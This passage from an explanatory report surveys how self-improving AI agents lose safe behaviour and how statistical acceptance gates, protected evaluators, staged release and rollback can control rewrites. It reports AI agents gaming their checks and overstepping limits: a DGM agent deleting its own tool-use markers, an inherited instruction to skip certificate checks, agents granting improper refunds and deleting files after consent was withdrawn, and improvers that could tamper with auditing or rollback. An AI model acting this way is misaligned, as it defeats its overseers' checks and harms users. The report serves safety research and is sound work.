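|---|---|---|
| Rescore the archive after the rules change | 22 of 48 histories unsafe | 0 of 48 |
| Return to the original program when every version fails | 14 of 14 cases unsafe | 0 of 14 |
| Edit the original program instead of the failed one | 14 of 42 unsafe after six generations | 1 of 42 |
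| Use the full tests from the first generation | 193 of 288 programs fully correct | 288 of 288 |

The benefit of editing the original rather than the failed version depended heavily on which model did the editing. Of the same 42 failed programs, GPT-5.6 Sol left none unsafe and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one, even when they edited the failed version.

With full testing from the start, the final programs still cost 43.4% less to run than the originals. Incomplete testing gave a 60.9% reduction, but a third of the programs were not fully correct. These figures exclude the cost of the tests, which exceeded the savings when each version handled only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, the total cost was about 37% below the original's.

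Rescoring worked less well on unfamiliar combinations of events, where 3 of the 48 programs were unsafe, compared with 25 without rescoring. The experiments also started with correct programs, written rules, and tests that applied those rules correctly. Developers of a deployed agent may have none of these, so the results are better evidence of how a selection procedure can preserve a fault than of how often this happens in practice.

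### Selection and inheritance

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* uses three ideas from evolution to describe how faults persist. Variation produces different candidates, selection determines which ones the system keeps, and inheritance carries their effects into later versions. Suppose two coding agents find a workaround that bypasses a permission check. One uses it once, while the other saves it as a skill, earns a high score and reuses it in later tasks. If developers then train a model on records of those tasks, the model may learn the workaround too, and deleting the saved skill would no longer remove it.

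The paper describes self-improving systems along three dimensions: how long changes last (*persistence*), what the system can change (*mutable scope*), and how much of the process runs without outside intervention (*loop closure*). In the permission experiments, changes could last for the whole run, but the system could change only a single program. The loop was only partly closed because people had supplied the rules and tests.

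Selection can raise risk even if the improver proposes no more bad edits than before. Let *rₖ* be the measured risk of candidate *k*, *qₖ* its share of the proposals, and *pₖ* its share after selection. The paper defines the *selection-induced risk shift* as

Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ.

Suppose the nightly script proposes two edits equally often. One leads to harmful actions in 10% of tests and the other in 30%, so the average risk is 20%. If the gate always accepts the second because it is faster, the shift is +10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. Researchers can calculate this only if they also keep and test the rejected edits.

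The paper proposes evaluation at four levels: one version of a system (a *state*), one accepted change (an *update*), a series of changes (a *trajectory*), and everything derived from a version (a *lineage*). A final test alone would have missed failures in the follow-up study of the permission experiments, where 39 of the 66 histories edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were unsafe at some point but all 66 ended fully correct. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that losses of ability were concentrated in a few runs, so average performance could rise while some runs got much worse.

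The evolutionary safety paper recommends testing whether self-modification caused a loss of safety by starting two identical systems, freezing one, and judging both with the same outside evaluator. It also proposes testing whether a fault has become embedded by removing its original source and seeing whether the behaviour remains. The paper does not report experiments that use either test.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that selection can remove safeguards. If a safety filter slows an agent down or blocks high-scoring answers, versions without the filter will score better. Selection did favour the loss of a check when the DGM agent deleted its own tool-use markers. Direct evidence that later versions can inherit faults comes from a deliberate attack. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that a contaminated benchmark led self-modifying coding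 agents to write vulnerable code on unrelated tasks, and that the fault persisted through later rounds of evolution.

### Losses through memory, workflows and training

Other experiments have found that agents built on general-purpose language models can also lose safe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent summarise useful strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references rather than rules raised the rate to only 66.9%.

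In a second experiment, a search procedure optimised an agent's workflow on ordinary programming problems. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. The workflow generated three answers and selected one, favouring detail. In one case it selected a program with working malicious communication over one that only simulated the communication.

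Safety can also fall suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, and the agent's behaviour remained stable until round 60. Shortly before that round, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether memories of harmless tasks were enough to make models less safe. They gave seven models such memories, left the weights unchanged, and measured how often the models carried out harmful requests on three benchmarks. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons. On one web benchmark, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

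A control experiment ruled out the longer prompt as the main cause. GPT-4o's rate on the same benchmark was 51% with memories it had collected as it worked, and 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the memories encourage the agent to act rather than refuse because they describe how to complete tasks. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

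Training can have a similar effect on the model itself. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites a computer-operating agent whose rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training.

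These before-and-after comparisons measure overall rates but don't trace each failure to a particular update. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to trace failures this way for personal assistants that rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. They paired each assistant with a copy that could not change itself, and used a language model to judge whether an earlier update had caused a failure. They found such failures with all three models they tested. Because they deliberately searched for tasks on which the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one did not, the failure rates would not apply to ordinary use.

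### Experiments that found no loss

Some self-editing programs remained safe. In the follow-up study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct program in all 792 generations. However, the same editor's programs failed in 22 of 24 cases when the rules changed, so correct results under one set of conditions did not ensure correct results under another.

The group also tested agents that handle airline and retail customers. The editor revised the agents' workflow notes and how they chose which past messages to keep. The researchers then took seven saved conversations, had the customer withdraw permission, and added neutral dialogue before asking for the agent's next action.

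| Neutral exchanges after withdrawal | Unauthorised proposals before evolution | After six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 224 | 0 of 224 |
| 4 | 42 of 224 | 40 of 224 |
| 12 | 21 of 224 | 17 of 224 |

The agents made unsafe proposals before self-improvement and did not make them more often afterwards. The test used only seven conversations, so it could have missed a small change, but it is still useful evidence that some kinds of self-editing do not weaken safety.

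All of these experiments, whether or not they found a loss of safe behaviour, used benchmarks, constructed tasks or simulated users. They show that safe behaviour can disappear even when there is no attacker and the weights are frozen, but they don't measure how often deployed agents fail. According to the survey of multimodal agents, it is an open question whether a loop with no human input can preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next.

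### Frozen weights and a changing harness

Capability can also change while the weights stay fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that auditors should therefore track changes to the harness as well as retraining. Their argument rests on a simple result that they call the *stationarity dichotomy*. Let *V* be the quality of the agent's work, *z₀* its first draft, *ηₜ* the gain in round *t*, and *B* a fixed ceiling on quality. Then

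η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀).

If the first draft scores 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.9, all later gains can total at most 0.5. The agent could gain 0.05 in each of ten rounds, but nothing after that. With a fixed ceiling, gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If every gain instead stays above some fixed positive amount, quality will eventually pass any ceiling, but this requires the set of changes the agent can reach to keep growing.

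The application to frozen models depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the reachable set without changing the weights. For example, an agent might write a script that isolates tests, then use it in later rounds to check patches it could not check before. The second is that each set of weights has a ceiling, whatever harness the model builds. Together, these assumptions imply that a frozen model must level off eventually, but that its progress need not slow steadily before then.

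The mathematics is sound, but we can infer little from it about actual agents. It doesn't establish how high the ultimate ceiling is, and gains can shrink even as the reachable set grows. Endless gains are impossible on a benchmark that stops at 100%, so that case matters only for goals without a maximum score.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found shrinking gains in practice. When a Claude Sonnet agent revised its work on 55 software problems, its average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the loop dropped each problem once it was solved, so later rounds had fewer and harder problems. The amount of code changed also fell during the session in 70% of real AI-assisted coding sessions with more than one saved change. Sessions by human programmers from before AI coding tools followed the same pattern, so a fixed reachable set is not needed to explain it.

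*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that ran the same model in 35 successive releases of the coding tool Qwen Code and found that quality fluctuated. The harness affected the results, as it did with the DGM, but this does not show that the reachable set keeps growing.

To test that, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping one model fixed and giving it four harnesses in turn:

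- **S0** has no tools.
- **S1** can run tests.
- **S2** can also search for code.
- **S3** can also write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. The second measure helps show whether the agent can solve new tasks or only needs fewer attempts to solve the same ones. If S2 solves a task on its second attempt and S1 needs 50, S2 is only faster. If S1 still fails after hundreds of attempts, S2 has probably extended what the model can do. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between evolving a harness and retrying.

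Nobody has run the experiment yet. If the hypothesis is right, richer harnesses should level off at higher shares of solved tasks, and only S3's plateau could rise during a run. If all four harnesses instead reached the same share, an auditor who checked only for retraining would have missed nothing on them.

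## Acceptance rules for source-code rewrites, and the arguments for them

A rewrite can remove a coding agent's permission checks and still pass every test its developers run. One response is a stricter acceptance rule, under which a rewrite takes effect only after it meets a stated standard of evidence. The Gödel machine has the strictest standard, which is proof, but few useful rewrites of a coding agent could meet it. Several groups have therefore designed rules that accept statistical evidence and limit how often it leads to a wrong decision.

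### The case for making rewrites conditional

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Later versions start from the rewritten code. A fault there can affect everything they do. Removing it later costs more than rejecting it at the start. | A lasting rewrite needs more evidence than a single answer does. |
| Accumulation | Each rewrite may introduce a serious fault. A loop makes many rewrites. | A risk that is acceptable for one rewrite may be unacceptable for the loop. |
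| Self-grading | The loop keeps the changes that its grader scores highest. Some of those scores are too high by mistake. | The evidence for adopting a change should come from a check that the loop cannot edit or learn to exploit. |
| Track record | Shallow rewrites are easier to undo. They go through the same gate and rollback procedure as deeper ones. | A good record at one depth is a reason to allow supervised rewrites at the next. |

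*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* traces a fault in Hyperagents to a single edit. Some tasks in a contaminated benchmark used self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject because no outside authority has verified them. In response, the meta agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, and its successors inherited that instruction. Rejecting the edit would have been much easier than finding its effects in every successor.

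The accumulation argument rests on simple arithmetic. If each rewrite is 99% safe, the probability that 100 independent rewrites are all safe is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 rewrites without a fault, the risk per rewrite must be about 0.05%. At a 1% risk, the chance is only 37%. Both figures assume that faults are independent and that no later rewrite repairs an earlier fault. If all the faults in a loop had one common cause, so that either every rewrite was faulty or none was, a 1% risk would leave 99% of loops safe. If no loop ever had more than one fault, the same risk would give every loop exactly one, and none would remain safe. The 37% illustrates how risk can build up, and real loops could do better or worse.

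The self-grading argument has the best experimental support. Luck made 99 useless proposals look helpful, and in the self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, the judge's approval rose but accuracy did not. The argument is weaker when the grader is exact, as a proof checker is, though even an exact grader can check the wrong thing.

The argument from a track record is the weakest. Even if every rewrite had the same independent chance of causing harm, it would take 299 harmless rewrites in a row to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 1%. A self-improving agent also changes with each rewrite, so the record covers a series of different agents. A hundred good prompt edits are little evidence that the agent can safely edit its improver. They do test the gate, the logs and the rollback procedure, and if those work, that is a reason to allow a supervised trial at the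 next depth.

### How many trials one rewrite needs

Suppose engineers want to adopt a rewritten agent only if it fails on fewer than 2% of tasks. They freeze the agent, give it *m* new tasks and accept it only if it completes them all. If it fails any, they may revise it and try again with new tasks, for at most eight attempts in total. They want at most a 5% chance of accepting an agent that doesn't meet the standard.

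Let ε be the failure rate they want to rule out and δ the total error they will tolerate.

1. An agent that fails at a rate of ε or more will pass *m* independent trials with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. The probability of wrongly accepting an agent at any of the eight looks is at most the sum of the eight separate probabilities, or 8(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Requiring 8(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

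m ≥ ln(δ/8) / ln(1 − ε).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials per look | Trials for all eight looks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 252 | 2,016 |
| 0.1% | 5,073 | 40,584 |

Lu used the 2% version to decide when a learning program could do without its teacher. In 1,800 simulated tasks, the rule never removed the teacher from a program whose true error rate was above 2%. A simpler rule removed the teacher once the program's predictions had stopped changing. In one setting, this left a program with a true error rate above 2% without a teacher in 193 of 600 tasks.

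The engineers may use the results of one look to revise the agent before the next, because each look uses new trials. But the trials within a look must be independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the 252 tasks were 12 bugs with 21 variations each, and the agent always fixed either all the variations of a bug or none, the test would contain only 12 independent trials. An agent with a 2% failure rate would then pass 78% of the time.

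A zero-failure rule also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks meets the 2% standard but would pass a look only about 8% of the time. Even one that fails on 0.1% would pass only 78% of the time.

Raising confidence takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the allowed failure rate. If the engineers wanted the 5% error limit to cover 100 rewrites together, they could allow each rewrite 0.05%, which would raise the number of trials per look from 252 to 480. Lowering the allowed failure rate from 2% to 0.1% would require about 20 times as many trials.

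### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Dividing the permitted error among rewrites is the central idea of the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM). Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test that a candidate scores better than the current version. They set one error budget for the entire run. With a budget of 5%, the loop has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting a rewrite that fails to improve the score. The protocol has five steps:

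1. The improver proposes rewrites and may screen them on development tasks.
2. The system chooses one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves part of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It compares the two versions on new evidence. It adopts the candidate only if the test succeeds and both versions are still the ones it froze.
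5. It records the result and charges the budget, even if the attempt failed or a crash interrupted it.

If δ is the total budget, attempt *k* can receive

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares never add up to more than δ, however long the loop runs. Failed attempts must count too, or a loop could restart its count and keep trying until a useless rewrite passed by luck.

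Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a program that chose settings for a numerical calculation, using 2,000 simulated histories of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any candidate that passed a quick screening, 76.5% of the histories included at least one adoption that didn't help. With SGM, no history did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. SGM used about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

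This result is stronger evidence for careful confirmation than for a shared error budget. A simpler gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level also made no errors, scored slightly higher and used fewer resources. With a stricter accuracy requirement in the same experiment, even quick screening made no errors, so SGM used more resources without any benefit.

A more realistic demonstration used an image classifier trained with different learning rates. The first candidate beat the current version by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation images, so the system adopted it. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on the development images. On the confirmation images, however, it was right in 401 cases where its parent was wrong and wrong in 405 where its parent was right, so the system kept the parent. These two attempts show that the procedure runs, but they provide little evidence about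 its long-term error rate.

SGM also requires the evidence to match what the system is adopting. A test on new images can show that one trained classifier is better, but showing that the training procedure will produce better classifiers in future takes several fresh training runs. Similarly, evidence that tonight's version of the coding agent fixes more bugs doesn't show that the script that produced it is better at improving the agent.

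### REUSE

New tasks with reliable answers are scarce, so most loops reuse the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways this leads to false promotions, meaning adopted changes that don't improve real performance. The best of several candidates may have scored highest by luck. Testing over many rounds makes it more likely that some change will pass by luck. And if the improver learns from earlier results, it can fit later candidates to the benchmark.

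The last problem is the hardest because standard tests assume that the candidate was designed without using the test data. Sun and colleagues address it with a gate called REUSE, which reports to the improver only which candidate won, or that none did. It does not reveal scores or failed tasks. Candidates can therefore depend on the benchmark only through the history of decisions, and the gate can divide its error budget among all possible histories.

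Suppose the coding agent's script proposes three rewrites per round. By round 10, the gate has promoted two rewrites. Those promotions could have happened in any 2 of the 9 earlier rounds, which gives 36 possibilities, and each could have selected any of three candidates, which gives another 9. There are 324 possible histories, each with three new candidates to test. In general, at round *t* after *p* promotions with *K* candidates per round, each comparison receives

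δₜ,ₚ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the total budget and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the promotion rounds.

Each round works as follows:

1. The gate runs every candidate and the current agent on the same benchmark tasks.
2. It ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. On the others, it counts the candidate's wins and losses.
3. It calculates the probability of at least that many wins if each of these tasks were a coin toss.
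4. A candidate passes if this probability is within its share of the budget. If several pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest average gain.
5. The gate tells the improver only which candidate it promoted, if any.

The standard rises quickly. With α = 0.05 and half of each share reserved for estimating the size of the gain, a candidate in the first round could pass with nine wins and no losses. In round 10, after two promotions, a candidate would need 26 wins and no losses.

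Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop that improved a program for classifying types of forest. A language model proposed changes over 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times. They judged each promotion on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with a benchmark of 2,000 examples:

| Gate | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain in points |
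|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Elite, a population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Tests each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divides the error budget equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Elite, which keeps the best-scoring candidate, had the highest proportion of false promotions, at 20.7%, and REUSE had none. But Elite's final gain was almost the same as REUSE's, so most of its false promotions did little lasting damage to performance. REUSE probably did better than the equal division because it uses more of its budget in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find.

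The experiment covers only one classification task, and the model proposing the changes stayed the same throughout. Applying REUSE to a self-editing agent would be harder. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), for example, diagnoses failures by reading benchmark logs, which would violate the rule that the improver sees only decisions, so its developers would need separate tasks for diagnosis. The guarantee also requires a benchmark that played no part in developing the initial system, which is difficult to ensure when a language model may have seen the benchmark in training.

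### The two-gate rule

A rewrite can raise an agent's score on the available data while making the agent so flexible that good results on a limited sample no longer predict good results elsewhere. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the *utility-learning tension* in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

For example, a program might divide points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign only once, but one of degree 9 can change sign nine times, so it can match any labelling of 10 points, even a random one. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it can eventually fit its data perfectly without getting any better at classifying new points.

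Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility, or *capacity*, by the largest number of points for which the program could match every possible labelling. They prove that general guarantees about learning hold if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the versions the agent could reach. Their rule has two gates:

- **Validation.** The error rate on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in any measurement and τ is the minimum real improvement.
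- **Capacity.** Everything the new version could represent must belong to a family that the developers chose in advance, with a capacity of at most *K*.

The factor of 2 is needed because the old version may look worse than it is by ε while the new version looks better than it is by ε. A measured improvement of at least 2ε + τ therefore means a real improvement of at least τ. This also limits the number of rewrites that can pass. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most 10 rewrites.

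Because ε covers every version in the chosen family at once, developers can reuse the validation data for any number of rewrites, provided that they set the limits before seeing it. The cost is a very large margin. Up to a constant factor,

ε ≈ √[(K + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the permitted chance of error. Taking the constant as 1, with K = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.10. The error rate would have to fall by more than 20 points for a rewrite to pass. With a million examples, it would have to fall by about 2 points.

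Capacity is also hard to limit for an agent that writes code. One way is to limit the program's length, since programs of at most *b* bits have a capacity of at most *b*. But even a 10-kilobyte harness has 80,000 bits, so reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 8 million validation tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than such worst-case calculations suggest, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but won't necessarily fail.

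*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to safety training and human feedback, which also rely on limited numbers of examples. If an agent's capacity grows without limit, those examples may no longer determine how it behaves in new situations, and later attempts to correct it may fail. This risk is a reason to consider capacity before a problem appears, but it is inferred from the theorem, not observed in existing agents.

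### Protecting the gate and recovering from mistakes

These guarantees all assume that the system can't change the gate. In SGM, a protected layer contains the evaluator, the confirmation data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget. The agent must not be able to edit any of these, or anything they rely on. The DGM agent that removed its tool-use markers edited the code that produced the checker's input, not the checker itself.

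The gate will eventually need to be improved. If the agent may propose changes to it, another gate has to judge them, which creates a regress. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, having someone outside the system enforce it, or requiring each change to preserve the same capacity limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Schmidhuber proposed judging a new utility function by the old one, but this would preserve any mistake in the old one. For current systems, the simplest solution is for people to change the gate and to treat earlier test results as out of date when they do.

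Staged release limits the damage from faults that the gate misses. Engineers might first run the new agent alongside the old one without letting it act, then give it 5% of the work, then half, then all of it. But rare faults may not appear during a small stage. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500 tasks. The chance rises to over 99% by 5,000 tasks, but someone would still have to recognise the fault.

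Rolling back a faulty agent should undo its other changes as well as restore the old code. The agent may have saved bad notes, written training data or created successors, and the old code could pick up the same fault from any of them. Engineers therefore need a record of what each version produced as well as a copy of the previous version. They also need to prevent the agent from changing the rollback procedure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that an improver able to modify auditing or rollback could undermine oversight of every later change.

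### Objections to gating

An agent's good record may not carry over to new conditions. In the permission experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs became unsafe once the rules changed. No sample from the old conditions can rule out such a failure. The best remedy is to tie permission to the conditions in which the agent earned it. A new language model, a new tool or a change in the rules would then suspend permission until the agent passed new tests. This works for changes the developers notice. A gradual change in the kinds of tasks users submit is harder to detect, so the developers also need to monitor the agent in use.

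Rewrites can also exploit flaws in a gate, even a protected one. STOP's "accuracy" of more than 1,000% came from a scoring function that the program could not edit. Returning only decisions, as REUSE does, makes such flaws harder to exploit because the improver learns little about the scoring. Several unrelated checks help too, since a rewrite would have to exploit them all. Neither measure helps if the checks share a flaw, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that recognises every bad program. The argument for gating is that an agent able to find a flaw in a protected gate could do at least as much harm if there were no gate.

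Strong evidence supports the objection that strict gates block useful changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on agents that rewrote their own harnesses to answer questions and write programs. Two versions of SGM accepted only three rewrites between them in 60 runs of 30 rounds. Wu and colleagues found in simulations that their gate accepted fewer useful rewrites than a simpler test did, and that almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of rewrites with no effect. They also proved that if each attempt can gather only a limited amount of new evidence, a fixed lifetime error budget will eventually stop the loop from adopting anything.

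Gao and colleagues' acceptance rule, TRUST, limits the proportion of bad rewrites instead of the chance of making even one mistake. Each time it accepts a rewrite, it can be more lenient with later ones. A language model assigns more of the error budget to promising candidates, but the limit holds even if the model is wrong about them.

| Gate | Accepted rewrites that did not help | Average final gain |
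|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

TRUST achieved this while accepting only 11–21% of the useful rewrites in each setting, so a gate can reject most useful rewrites without reducing the final result. But its formal guarantee was much weaker than its performance. As configured in the experiment, TRUST guaranteed only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted rewrites would make the agent worse by 10 points or more. That may be acceptable for rewrites that affect an agent's bug-fixing score, but not for rewrites that affect its permission checks.

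Another reply is to apply the strict gate at release instead of during the search. Developers can keep lower-scoring agents, like two of the ancestors of the DGM's best agent, in a sandboxed archive and apply the gate only when an agent is about to do real work or edit other agents outside the sandbox.

The most serious objection is that these rules test capability, not safety. SGM, REUSE and TRUST as tested, and the two-gate rule all judge a rewrite by whether a score improved. Wu and colleagues state that SGM does not limit catastrophic losses, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. A rewrite that fixes two more bugs in every hundred but deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 tasks would very likely pass any of these gates. Ruling out a failure that rare by sampling ordinary tasks would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, even if the results were checked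 only once.

Developers can do better by testing safety separately and creating the dangerous situations on purpose. If an agent deletes files without permission only after a user withdraws consent, a few hundred tests of that situation will reveal more about its safety than 30,000 ordinary bug reports would. Developers would require a rewrite to pass both the safety tests and the ordinary tests, so that a higher score could never compensate for a safety failure. Full safety testing from the start worked well in the permission experiments, but it can't detect a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. This is the main reason to keep staged release and human review even after an agent has passed every test.

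### An illustrative permission ladder

The following ladder is an untested illustration for the coding agent. Its numbers are arbitrary, except for the sample sizes calculated above. The first two rungs have a meta-depth of 1, the third 2 and the fourth 3.

| Rung | The agent may rewrite | Evidence needed to reach the rung | Who approves each rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its prompts and notes | 252 new tasks without a failure | The gate, with an engineer reviewing a sample |
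| 2 | Its tools and other task code | 50 rewrites on rung 1 without a safety failure, and a successful practice rollback | The gate, followed by staged release |
| 3 | The nightly script that proposes edits | 100 rewrites on rung 2 without a safety failure | An engineer, after a swap test and 5,073 permission tests |
| 4 | The monthly routine that revises the script | Several approved scripts that each won a swap test | Two engineers, after the same tests on the scripts it produces |
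| None | The tests, permission checks, logs, error budget and rollback procedure | None is enough | People make these changes themselves |

Suppose the agent has made 100 rewrites on rung 2 without a safety failure. If the rewrites were independent and equally risky, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such rewrites cause a safety failure. This evidence is too weak to let the agent rewrite its nightly script unsupervised, but it is strong enough to let the agent propose a new script.

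The agent proposes a script that groups failures by cause. The engineers run the old and new scripts five times each, in pairs that start from the same agent with the same budget. The new script produces the better agent in all five pairs. If the scripts were equally good, this would happen about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Four wins out of five would not have been enough, because the new script would win at least four pairs by luck about 19% of the time.

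The engineers then test an agent produced by the new script on 5,073 tasks in which it must respect a change in permission. On one task, it deletes a file after the owner has withdrawn consent, because the script included a suggestion to remember permissions to save time. The engineers reject the script despite its five wins. The agent removes the suggestion and submits a revised script, which must win a new swap test and pass a new set of 5,073 tasks. This is the second of eight permitted looks.

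The revised script passes. An engineer approves it, and for the first month it edits only a copy of the agent that handles 5% of the bug reports. Six months later, the company switches to a new language model. The agent's record no longer describes the running system, so the engineers return the agent to the first rung and run the tests again.

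## AI laboratories automating their own research

A company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind already has every part of a self-improvement loop. The system being improved is its current model and the code that trains models. The improver is its research staff, working with that model. Researchers score proposed changes with experiments and benchmarks, managers decide which changes go into the next training run, and that run produces a new model for the next round. Such a loop can be recursive even with people involved throughout.

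### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, is an early case with a measured gain. Engineers give it a program, mark the parts it may change, and supply a function that scores the results. It then repeats four steps:

1. It takes earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits to the code.
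3. The scoring function runs each edited program.
4. The database keeps promising programs for use in later prompts.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve worked on helps to train Gemini itself. Training consists largely of multiplying huge matrices, and a routine called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that fit on the chip. The best way to split them depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the researchers tested the best rules it found on the other half. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel accounts for about 5% of the training time.

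Gemini proposed edits that made a later Gemini train faster, which closes the loop. But the saving was only 1%, which makes the next model slightly cheaper to train without making it better at proposing edits. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and noted that feedback into the next version took months. The engineers may have benefited more, since days of automated search replaced months of work on the kernel.

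### What Claude does at Anthropic

AlphaEvolve's gain came from one routine with an exact score, whereas Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all its research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company grades its research by automation level (AL). At AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. According to the R&D Automation Index, Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

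The index relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be lenient because they are related to the systems they grade. A lenient model could report 26% when the true figure is 15%. To explain the whole rise, the ratings would probably have had to become much more lenient between February and August.

The index also measures a share of work, not the speed of research. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time people would have needed. If that part of the research now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If supervising Claude took half as long as doing the work, research would be about 1.15 times as fast (1/0.87). Claude also helps with research that people lead, so the actual speed-up could be larger than either figure.

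The company's figures for code are more striking but harder to interpret. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines without regard to quality. Engineers still have to decide what to build and review Claude's code. Models may also use more lines for the same job.

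Thomas Kwa of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new lines of code were as good and as concise as the old ones. Under several standard economic models, he found that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. He noted that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

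In a simple model, the effect of extra code on research output depends on the weight of code, s. Output is proportional to CˢW¹⁻ˢ, where C is the amount of useful code and W is all other work. If C rises eightfold and W stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ˢ, which is 2.8 if s is 1/2, 2 if s is 1/3 and 1.7 if s is 1/4. If half the new lines are padding, C rises only fourfold, and these factors fall to 2, 1.6 and 1.4.

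Tom's Hardware reported two of Anthropic's other measurements. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AlphaEvolve did the same kind of job on production code that experts had already tuned, and saved 1%, so a large gain on a test program is a poor guide to the savings in a real training run. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public.

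### OpenAI's research intern

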